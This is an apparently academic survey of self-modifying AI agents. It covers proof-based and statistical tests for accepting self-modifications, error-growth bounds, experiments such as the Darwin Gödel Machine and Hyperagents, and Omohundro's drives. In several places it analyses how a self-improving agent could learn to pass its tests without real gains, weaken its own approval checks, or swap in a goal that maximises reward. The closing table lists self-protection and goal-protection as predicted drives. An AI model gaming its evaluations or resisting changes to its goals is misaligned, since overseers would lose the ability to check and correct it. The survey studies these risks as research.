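### Trusting a successor that also relies on proofs

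*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. The most straightforward way to formalise this runs into a difficulty that the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the parcel robot lifts a heavy parcel only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the lift is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The robot cannot work out in advance every lift the successor will make, so it needs a general guarantee: whenever $T$ proves that a lift is safe, the lift is safe. If $\varphi$ stands for "this lift is safe" and $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", the robot has to prove $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for every lift. Löb's theorem states that

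$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

A robot with the general guarantee could prove that every lift is safe, even the dangerous ones, so a sound system cannot provide that guarantee.

The reason is easiest to see when $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. "If $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that $T$ never proves 0 = 1, so it is equivalent to the consistency of $T$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

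The robot could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system, which $T$ can prove to be reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system. A robot at the top of a stack of ten systems could approve only nine generations. Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with limited resources.

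The obstacle matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later modifications that the present one affects. But the machine may be unable to prove the theorem if a rewrite's value depends on the proofs its successor will find. It is more likely to succeed when it can show directly that the new program takes the same actions as the old one, only sooner.

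Agents can also avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities instead of requiring certainty, an observation that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit to Stuart Armstrong in *Understanding Trust*. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

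### Keeping changes that speed up reward

The success-story algorithm, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering published in 1997, needs no proof. The agent makes changes first and judges them later. For each change it stores the old settings, the time, and the total reward so far. At intervals it checks whether reward has come faster since each surviving change than since the one before it. If the surviving changes happened at times $v_1<v_2<\dots$ and $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$, the agent requires

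$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1}<\frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2}<\dots$$

If this fails, the agent undoes the latest change and checks again, until the inequalities hold or no changes are left.

Suppose the parcel robot makes one change at step 100, when it has earned 40 in total, and another at step 150, when its total is 65. By step 200 its total is 85.

| Period | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
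|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 85 | 200 | 0.425 |
| Since the change at step 100 | 45 | 100 | 0.450 |
| Since the change at step 150 | 20 | 50 | 0.400 |

Reward has slowed since the change at step 150, so the robot restores the settings it had before that change. It keeps the change at step 100 because 0.450 is more than 0.425.

The rule counts every step, including those the agent spends learning and making changes, so these steps lower its reward per step. The rule therefore accounts for the time a change takes without a separate estimate. It also credits a change with the later improvements that change makes possible, so it suits changes to how the agent learns.

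The rule can give the wrong result by chance. If each step brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise 0, the average over 50 steps has a standard deviation of 0.07. The drop to 0.40 could easily be bad luck, and the robot may have undone a useful change. An outside event, such as the arrival of easier parcels, can also make a change look better than it is. The rule works only for changes that the agent survives and can reverse.

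### Why no automatic test is perfect

An agent that cannot risk trying changes on itself needs a test that accepts or rejects each one beforehand. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test can work for all programs, always finish, and accept exactly those changes that are improvements.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0, which includes the case where it runs forever. Let the present program $p$ score 0. For any test $V$, one can write a candidate $q$ that does the following:

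1. It runs $V$ to find out whether $V$ would accept $q$ as a replacement for $p$.
2. If $V$ would accept it, it outputs 0.
3. If $V$ would reject it, it outputs 1.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the test accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement. If the test rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and the test has missed an improvement. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some possible behaviour scores higher than another.

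This result alone does the agent little harm, because the test could reject $q$ and accept a simpler program that always outputs 1, which is just as good. Moser and colleagues therefore consider an easier task, in which a search procedure receives a list of candidates and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. They construct a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 if the search does not. Every other entry is a copy of $p$. If the search returns the first entry, that entry outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search returns anything else, or nothing, the first entry outputs 1, so the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

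No randomized test can always finish and give the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If one existed, a computer could run it on every possible sequence of coin tosses, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that probability is at least one half. This procedure would be a deterministic test that is never wrong, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the test from whoever writes the candidates makes $q$ harder to construct, but $q$ still exists. The theorems do not cover a test that consults a person.

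A test can avoid accepting any bad candidate by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good one by accepting everything. Requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, is a more useful way to rule out bad candidates. But Moser and colleagues show that, with their score, such a test must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that $q$ improves on $p$ requires proving that $p$ scores 0, and no sound proof system can do that for every program that never outputs 1.

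These are worst-case results that draw mainly on older ideas. The first theorem, as its authors acknowledge, is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), by which no program can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A test could still work well on the candidates an agent is likely to meet. The results do point to a practical risk when candidates can depend on the test. A program that learns from earlier acceptances and rejections can learn to predict the test and then write candidates that pass it without doing the task better.

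### Tests with a time limit

A complete search becomes possible if the score has a time limit. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the agent considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each. The agent can then run them all and return the first that scores higher than the present program. With 100 proposals, 1,000 steps to generate each and 1,000 to run each, the simulations take at most 201,000 steps, including a run of the present program. The candidate $q$ now times out and scores 0, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps.

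The guarantee now applies only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Each change makes the program fast at one more task, but it also makes the program fail at another that it used to solve slowly. With six tasks, the series runs as follows:

| Changes made | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly to count | True score |
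|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The test accepts all three changes, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks. None of these changes is designed to exploit the test. PowerPlay's check on old tasks would also miss the loss if it used the same time limit, because tasks that the program solved too slowly never counted as solved. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the candidates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

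### Choosing the best of many candidates

Most tests use a sample of tasks, so chance affects the scores. Its effect is larger when an agent tests many candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of tasks and generates 100 candidates that are no better. It tests each candidate independently on 400 items. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{400}}=0.025$$

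or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will appear to be about 6 points better than the present agent. The chance that at least one candidate scores 55% or more is above 90%.

The agent can remove this bias by testing the winner again on 400 new items, where its expected score is 50%. Alternatively, it could require a score of about 58% on the original test, which would keep the chance of accepting any of the 100 useless candidates below about 5%. But a candidate that really is 5 points better would then pass only about one time in ten. With 4,000 items per candidate, the best useless candidate would appear only about 2 points better.

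The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. If the candidates are near-copies and answer the same items, their scores will rise and fall together, so the best score will be closer to the others.

### A margin and a cap

Wang and colleagues account for selection by bounding the error of every model (a rule that labels examples) the agent could choose, however many it tests. They measure the capacity of a set of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way.

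In one example, a learner labels points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign at most $d$ times, so polynomials of that degree can give any $d+1$ points any labels but cannot give $d+2$ points alternating labels. Their capacity is therefore $d+1$. Suppose someone labels ten points by tossing a coin, and the learner keeps raising the degree to fit them better. At degree 9 it can match all ten labels, but it will still label new points correctly only half the time.

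Wang and colleagues prove that learning remains possible if and only if the whole set of models that the agent could reach by modifying itself has finite capacity. Learning here means that, for any margin of error and level of confidence, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come that close to the best model in the set with that confidence, whatever the source of the examples. The condition covers all the reachable models together because an agent could move between sets that each contain a single model, and so have a capacity of 0, yet eventually reach every possible model.

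The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every source of data, but an agent may still succeed with a particular source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case results suggest. They argue for a cap on the size of an agent's set of models because an agent that keeps enlarging this set can no longer rely on a guarantee that its gains are real.

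Their two-part rule therefore keeps the agent's models within a set whose capacity is at most $K$, and requires the error on held-out data to fall by at least

$$2\varepsilon+\tau$$

With high probability, every model in the capped set has a measured error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. The smallest real reduction in error that the agent accepts is $\tau$. If $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\tau=0.01$, the measured error has to fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau=0.07$. At worst, the old model's measured error is 0.03 too high and the new model's is 0.03 too low. That accounts for 0.06 of the drop, leaving a real reduction of at least 0.01.

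Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.30, the best model in the set has an error of 0.10, and $\tau = 0.01$, the agent can make at most 20 changes. It may reuse the same held-out data for all of them if it fixed the set of models, the cap and the margin before looking at that data. If it adjusts any of these to suit the results, it needs new data or a method designed for reuse.

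This protection makes the rule cautious. In the example with 100 candidates, there is about a 95% chance that every score, including the present agent's, lies within 8.7 points of its true value. A candidate would therefore have to outscore the present agent by more than 17 points, so the rule would almost never accept one that was truly 5 points better. With ten times as many items, the required lead falls to about 5.5 points plus $\tau$.

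The agent must also be unable to weaken the test. If it can edit the part that approves changes, it may gain by raising the cap. Wang and colleagues suggest making that part unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to it to preserve the cap. They say they have not fully solved the regress that the last option creates.

### Gains that add up

The series of changes that lowers the true score shows that passing a test repeatedly does not guarantee progress. Cai and colleagues give conditions under which the gains do add up. Their basic rule, described earlier, weighs improvements on failed tasks against possible losses on the rest. If the measured improvements must add at least $\tau$ to the overall score, the measured change on the rest may be at most $\delta$, $Z$ is the measured failure rate, and $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_Z$ are the largest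 likely errors in the three measurements, the guaranteed gain is

$$\Delta=\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)$$

The agent accepts a candidate only if $\Delta$ is positive. With $\tau=0.08$, $\delta=0.05$, $Z=0.4$ and all three errors at 0.02, $\Delta$ is 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.62 × 0.07, or about 0.017. The designer can limit the probability of installing a candidate whose true gain is smaller than $\Delta$.

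Over many rounds, these probabilities and gains can be added, even if the rounds are not independent. If each of ten rounds has at most a 0.5% chance of such a mistake, there is at least a 95% chance that the final agent is better than the first by the sum of the guaranteed gains. The agent needs new measurements after each change, because the successor may fail at different tasks from its parent.

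The test can accept only modifications that the agent generates. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a candidate that truly meets the requirements, and a 5% chance of producing one that exceeds them by enough to pass whenever the measurements are within their error limits. If the chance that any measurement falls outside those limits is at most 5% across 20 attempts, the chance of adopting a modification that meets the requirements is between 61% and 88%.

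An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that a reliable test can reject most real improvements. A language model generated 288 modifications to the surrounding code it uses to solve data-science problems. A validation test with 48 tasks in each of four settings approved only two of the modifications. When the researchers ran the candidates on further tasks, about a third had average scores that met the target for improvement. Some of those probably did so by luck, since each agent ran only three times on each task. But one rejected candidate also passed a more careful check with new runs, which put its overall gain on those tasks at 5.6 points or more. It had failed validation because the lower bound on its improvement was 0.038, below the target of 0.05.

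Cai and colleagues also mention work on the risk of accepting harmful changes over repeated tests, including a "statistical Gödel machine" by Wu and colleagues (2025). The name fits the approach of replacing proof with a limit on the probability of error.

### What is left to test when goals change

All these tests compare the old and new agents by a score that stays the same:

| Test | What it holds fixed |
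|---|---|
| Gödel machine | The utility function in its axioms |
| Success-story algorithm | The meaning of a unit of reward |
| Time-limited search | The tasks, the time limit and what counts as success |
| Margin and cap | The measure of error and the source of the data |
| Cai and colleagues' test | The reward for each task and the mix of tasks |

A modification that changes how an agent is scored can pass a test it would otherwise fail. The robot that sorts 10% of its damaged parcels correctly, for example, can adopt a goal that scores every step as 1. Under the success-story algorithm, it would keep this change because its reward would rise from 0.1 to 1 per step. A Gödel machine would have to prove that the change was useful under its present utility function, and it could not, because the robot would stop sorting. But if something outside the machine replaced its goal, its axioms would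 describe a utility function that it no longer had.

An agent with a fixed higher-order objective can score a proposed modification by that objective. For other agents without a fixed terminal goal, the test depends on what they can still compare.

A satisficer only has to show that a candidate reaches its aspiration level, so it does not need to measure its present program. If the level is 50% and the candidate succeeds on 55% of 400 items, the true rate is above 50% with about 95% confidence. But if the satisficer keeps testing candidates until one passes, it faces the same selection problem. If 100 candidates are all exactly at the level and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly pass.

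An agent with incomplete preferences can call a modification an improvement only if it produces a gain at every permitted weight. The planner's earlier rewrite, which raises cheapness by 3 and lowers safety by 1, passes this test before costs, whether cheapness has a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. But suppose these figures are measurements that could each be wrong by up to 1. At worst, cheapness rises by only 2 and safety falls by 2, so the rewrite gains 0.4 at the higher weight but loses 0.4 at the lower one. The planner has to measure more precisely before it can call the rewrite an improvement.

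An agent that is unsure of its goal can test a candidate against each possible goal and store the results separately. Suppose a rewrite raises the household robot's score for speed by 0.1 and lowers its score for quiet by 0.05. With equal weights, the rewrite raises the average score by 0.025. If the owner's later behaviour raises the weight of quiet to 0.8, the rewrite lowers the average by 0.02. The robot can work this out from the stored results and restore its old program, whereas it would have to repeat the tests if it had stored only the average.

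An agent that cannot list the goals it may later have can still check properties that do not depend on them, such as whether the new program runs, how much memory it uses, whether its capacity stays under the cap, and whether the agent can undo the change. An agent that has no preferences can make only these checks.

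## Working out what happens over many modifications

A test can accept a change slightly worse than the best available. One such mistake does little harm, but each successor chooses the next, so small errors may build up. Everitt and colleagues proved that this can't happen to a realistic agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek and colleagues worked out how much an agent can lose if its choices fall slightly short of the best.

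### How errors of choice can grow

Suppose that at step 1 the agent's plan, including every successor it will install, is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best plan. Let $\delta$ be the average loss from step $t$ onward, measured at step $t$. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, which cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. An agent also can't lose more than the maximum value, so

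$$\delta\le\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the maximum value is 100 and the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible average loss from that step onward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 301 | 0.20 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The bound doubles about every 69 steps and reaches its cap at about step 917.

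An agent can come very close to this bound. Suppose the parcel robot installs a new program at every step and sorts every parcel correctly for 917 steps, but the program that takes over at step 918 never sorts anything. Valued at step 1, this plan is worth only 0.0099 less than sorting forever, so it is within the permitted error. At step 701 the robot still sorts perfectly, but its future is worth 11 less than it could be, and by step 918 its future is worth nothing.

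An agent with a lower discount factor can deteriorate sooner. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound reaches its cap of 10 at about step 67, while at $\gamma=0.999$ it reaches its cap of 1,000 at about step 11,500. Someone who discounts the future at the agent's rate has lost only 0.01 in either case. The growth in the bound matters to people who care about the robot's work at step 918 as much as at step 1, and who gave it a discount factor only to make planning easier.

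The bound applies to an average over everything the agent might observe. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a certain label at the first step, it can immediately install a program that stops work forever if that label appears. The average loss is still below 0.01, but if the label appears, the robot loses almost everything at once.

This kind of decline can occur without self-modification. A robot with the single policy "sort for 917 steps, then stop" would lose just as much. Tětek and colleagues conclude that agents that don't modify themselves avoid the growth in loss, but this holds only if the agent stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan in every situation, including at step 918. A designer could impose the same requirement on each successor, measured from the step at which it takes over. The robot's plan would then fail at step 2, when the remaining loss first exceeds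 0.01. Detecting that failure at step 2 would require predicting what happens 916 steps later. Testing only current sorting accuracy would not reveal the problem until step 918.

### Errors that do not grow

An agent can also choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. Tětek and colleagues prove that the most it can lose then stays the same however often it modifies itself. The agent never installs a successor that is worse by its own standard, so later modifications add no further error.

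Suppose the agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. The agent may score two actions at 0.99 when they are really worth 1 and 0.98, and then choose the worse one every time. It loses 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 2 at $\gamma=0.99$. In general, if the error is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The growing bound for errors of choice passes this constant bound at about step 528.

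A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which is 99.5 out of a possible 100. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. Careful handling never breaks it, and rough handling has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that believes both have a 1% chance may choose rough handling, which is worth about 33 instead of 100.

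An agent can also lose a lot of value by using the wrong discount factor. Suppose the correct factor is 0.995 and the agent uses 0.99. It can earn 1 per step for the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for the first 69 steps and 1 per step from then on. The agent narrowly prefers the first option. Discounted at 0.995, the first option is worth about 58.5 and the second about 141.5, so the agent loses about 83.

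These figures don't show which kind of error is worst, because they measure error in different units. For errors of choice, $\varepsilon$ is an amount of total value, whereas for errors of utility and belief it is an error at each step. The bounds are also all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that real agents need not do this badly. They suggest studying agents whose errors are usually small but occasionally large.

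### What loss means without an original goal

Each of these losses uses the original utility function to compare the agent's results with the best it could have achieved. If that function gives every outcome the same value, all plans tie and the loss is always 0. The bound then holds, but it doesn't restrict what the agent may become.

If the agent chooses its goals by a fixed higher-order objective, the modeller can use that objective as the utility function. Replacing one goal with another is then a loss only if it lowers the score on that objective. Without such an objective, the size of the loss depends on which goal the modeller uses to measure it. If a robot's goal drifts from sorting parcels to tidying the warehouse, and it tidies perfectly but sorts nothing, its loss is 100 measured by the old goal and zero measured by the new one.

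For an agent with incomplete preferences, the modeller can calculate the loss from a series of changes at each permitted weight. Suppose the planner makes ten changes, each of which lowers cheapness by 1 and raises safety by 1. Together they gain 2 if cheapness has a weight of 0.4 and lose 2 if it has a weight of 0.6. Ten further changes then reverse the first ten, and each loses an extra 0.1 at every weight. The planner's preferences never ranked a change below staying as it was, but the twenty changes together lose 1 at every weight. The Caprice Rule prevents this only if the planner compares the whole series of changes with doing nothing.

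A satisficer deliberately accepts plans that may be worse than the best one. If the parcel robot accepts any plan worth at least 6 when the best is worth 6.75, its permitted error is 0.75. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound reaches its cap of 10 at about step 26. But if the robot checks its plan against the aspiration level of 6 at every step, it can detect when the plan's value has fallen below that level and look for another.

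### When returns diminish

Improvements may also build up, and the question is then whether they can continue at the same rate. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that revises its work in rounds. If round $t$ adds $\eta_t$ to a quality score that starts at $V_0$ and cannot exceed $B$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t\le B-V_0$$

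An agent whose score starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 0.9 can gain at most 0.5 in total, so at most 50 rounds can add 0.01 or more. The gains must therefore approach zero.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues link the ceiling to the set of changes the agent can reach. They argue that returns diminish while this set is fixed, and that the agent can escape diminishing returns only if the set keeps expanding. But expansion isn't enough, because gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on never add up to more than 0.2, even if each depends on a new tool.

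The proof concerns a ceiling on the score, and the link to a fixed set of changes is an assumption. A test scored from 0 to 100% has a ceiling however quickly the agent's options expand. If a score has no maximum, repeating the same kind of change may raise it forever. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended objective need not have a maximum. For an agent that sets its own goals, the result therefore depends on its higher-order objective. An information-seeking agent with a finite amount left to learn must run into diminishing returns. PowerPlay's count of solved tasks has no maximum, although its tasks may become trivial.

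Their main concern is language-model agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates to an agent's model, which are slower but more lasting, from updates to the scaffold, or harness, around it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that an unchanged model ultimately limits what the agent can do, but that a better scaffold can let it do more within that limit. For instance, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then reuse it to check repairs it couldn't check before. Developers who repeat safety assessments only after retraining the model could miss such gains.

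Using more agents doesn't remove the ceiling. Picking the best answer from several agents only reaches the ceiling of the best agent. A majority vote can do better if the agents fail on different tasks, but in a test with 30 agents from one model family, most of the agents failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks.

The same researchers measured returns by giving two Claude models four rounds to repair each of 55 software problems. The average gains between rounds were:

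| Model | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 | Round 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

Each of Sonnet's gains was about 43% of the previous one. If that continued, all later rounds together would add only about 0.02. But the procedure stopped work on a problem once the agent solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder problems. The gains could have shrunk for that reason even without a ceiling.

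In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by people working before AI tools, so it may just be how editing normally goes. They propose, but did not run, an experiment that could identify the cause. It would keep the model fixed and give the agent more abilities in stages, first running tests, then searching code, then writing tools it can keep. If their hypothesis is right, some new abilities should let the agent solve problems it previously couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

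### Systems that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming agent that can edit its own tools, prompts and way of working, while its language model stays the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system selects an agent from its archive. That agent writes a modified version of itself, which the system tests on programming tasks.

The system archives any variant that runs and can still edit code, even if the variant scores lower than its parent. Every archived agent has some chance of becoming a parent, and the chance is greater for agents with higher scores or fewer offspring. Two ancestors of the final best agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that required a gain at each step would have rejected them.

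Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, where the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped with other models and benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the modified agent solved 59.5%.

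SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to have serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons between designs tested on the same problems are more informative, and the gain on Polyglot doesn't depend on this benchmark. He describes a related system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, as following the same pattern, in which an editor revises an agent after seeing one of its failures and an evaluator decides whether to keep the revision.

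The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on programming skill being useful for self-modification. An agent whose task was writing poetry, for example, couldn't rely on this, because getting better at poetry wouldn't make it better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, which can edit both. The system also keeps an archive. In the main experiments, people still fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for selecting parents.

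*Hyperagents* and the Darwin Gödel Machine project each compared the full system with two other versions, one in which the initial agent made every edit and one that kept only the latest working agent. The *Hyperagents* figures are medians over five runs on new tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine figures are the best scores from one public run of each design.

| Design | Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Hyperagents, predicting paper acceptance | Hyperagents, designing rewards for a robot |
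|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20% | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 50% | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39% | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 23% | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The initial score of 0 for predicting paper acceptance exaggerates the improvement, because part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the new tasks by hand scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the full system's advantage over it was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's.

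Another test gives more direct evidence that the new system became better at improving agents. The researchers took programs that had developed on the paper and robot tasks and used them, without further changes to the editing part, to improve an agent that grades mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds their median gain was large, while the initial editing program's was 0. The developed programs had acquired general methods such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. However, the researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, which would require evidence that each improvement makes later ones come faster over a long series.

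### Whether failures guide the changes

An agent's scores can rise even if it doesn't understand what to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random and shows a record of the failure to a language model, which proposes a change. If the record guides the change, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks the parent failed.

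He found no sign of this in the system's public logs. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the chosen task, when about 16 would have done so by chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points. Early in one run, three different failures each led to a proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

That proposal may have been good, because the system requests general improvements, and a change that helped equally with every failure would show no special effect on the chosen task. But He also found that the average modification changed the SWE-bench score by only 1.1 points, so most of the improvement could have come from selection. If modifications are equally likely to add or subtract 6 points, an agent that keeps them all does not improve on average, while one that keeps only the gains improves by an average of 3 points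 per attempt.

To test this explanation, He simulated the runs with modifications whose true average effect was zero:

| Design | Median best score in simulations | Best score in the real run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 50% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 44% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23% |

The simulation used some figures, such as how much scores varied, from the same runs, so it shows that selection is enough to explain the results but doesn't rule out other causes.

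These logs also provide little evidence of a strong feedback loop. Better agents did not make more valuable edits, and the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points per ten generations. The agents did become better at producing variants that worked at all. Their success rate rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second, whereas the rate fell from 42% to 23% when the initial agent made every edit. The benefit from this improvement is limited, because raising the success rate from 43% to 100% would increase the number of working variants by a factor of only 2.3.

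In separate experiments by He, small language models revised their own written instructions. A model fixed 52% of the mistakes it was shown and 27% of its other mistakes, but its overall score fell by 19 points, partly because many revisions changed a line that controlled the length and format of answers. When He added harmful rules to the instructions beforehand, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points. Showing an agent its mistakes can therefore direct its changes, but those changes may still make it worse unless the mistakes have a cause it can fix.

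In a second study, the models could not edit the format line, and the large losses disappeared. One model repaired a mistake 20 percentage points more often when it saw that mistake than when it saw another of the same kind. For the other model, the difference was 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Repairing the chosen mistake did not reliably improve performance on new questions.

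### Measuring drift

An agent that gets better at its tasks might still move away from its original goal. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure this in a language model that repeatedly revised its answers to 189 problems in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. Their index compares each revised answer with the first one:

$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

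The distribution term measures how far recent answers, as a group, have moved from the early ones. The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds. Its averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.35, below the warning threshold of 0.44, while quality improved by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

The index measures changes in text, which may have little to do with goals. Suppose a revision leaves a program's meaning almost the same but rearranges its layout, giving changes of 0.1 in meaning, 0.2 in distribution, 0.9 in structure and 0.3 in vocabulary. The index is then 0.32, the same as the average for the programming tasks. Correcting a wrong answer also raises the index. An agent that acquired a new goal but kept giving the same answers would score 0.

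The procedure also stops when the index passes the threshold, which helps keep the averages low. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the model without their safeguards, so the results don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also reports in one place that the revisions settled for 27.5% of the problems, and in another that they settled for 91.5%. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether repeated improvement changes an agent's goals.

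Human judgement can help prevent drift. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's observation that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

### Looking for the predicted losses

None of these experiments really tests the error-growth bound. The bound is an upper limit, so an agent that improves doesn't contradict it. The experiments may also be too short. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound after 80 steps is about 0.022 out of 100, and a benchmark of a few hundred tasks couldn't detect such a small loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent by the same outside standard, which makes a series like the parcel robot's less likely to go unnoticed.

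The version without an archive comes closest, because each working agent replaces its parent regardless of its score. Its edits changed the score by an average of +0.1 points, so there was no sign of rapid decline. But this average comes from only 25 edits, and the system still discarded any agent that had lost the ability to edit code.

A better test would let an agent choose its own successors for hundreds of generations, with nobody removing the bad ones. Researchers would keep a private copy of the original standard and measure every generation against it. They could then compare this agent with one whose successors each had to meet that standard. If errors in choosing successors accumulate as the bound allows, the unchecked agent should eventually score lower than the checked one, although a single run without a decline would not refute a worst-case result.

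For agents without a fixed terminal goal, the evidence is weaker still. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change much of how it works, but people decide what counts as success. Hyperagents can also change how they propose improvements, and in a preliminary experiment they changed how the system selects parents. People still set the tests, so both systems provide evidence about self-improvement under a fixed outer objective. An experiment on agents that choose their own objectives would have to let the standard for success change too, and record the results by both the old standard and the new one.

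## Deriving predictions about power, survival and further self-improvement

Without such experiments, a modeller has to derive an agent's behaviour from assumptions about its goals. In the best-known attempt, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless something counteracts them.

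### Omohundro's drives

| The agent will tend to | Because | What this assumes about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| improve itself | a better program achieves more | The goal lasts until the improvement pays off |
| clarify its goals and express them as a utility function | conflicting choices waste effort | There is already a goal to clarify |
| protect its utility function | a successor with another goal would do less for this one | The present goal is fixed as the standard for judging every future |
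| protect itself | a destroyed agent can do nothing more for its goal | The goal concerns later events that the agent can affect |
| gather resources | resources let it do more | The goal lasts, and the agent can serve it better with more than it has |
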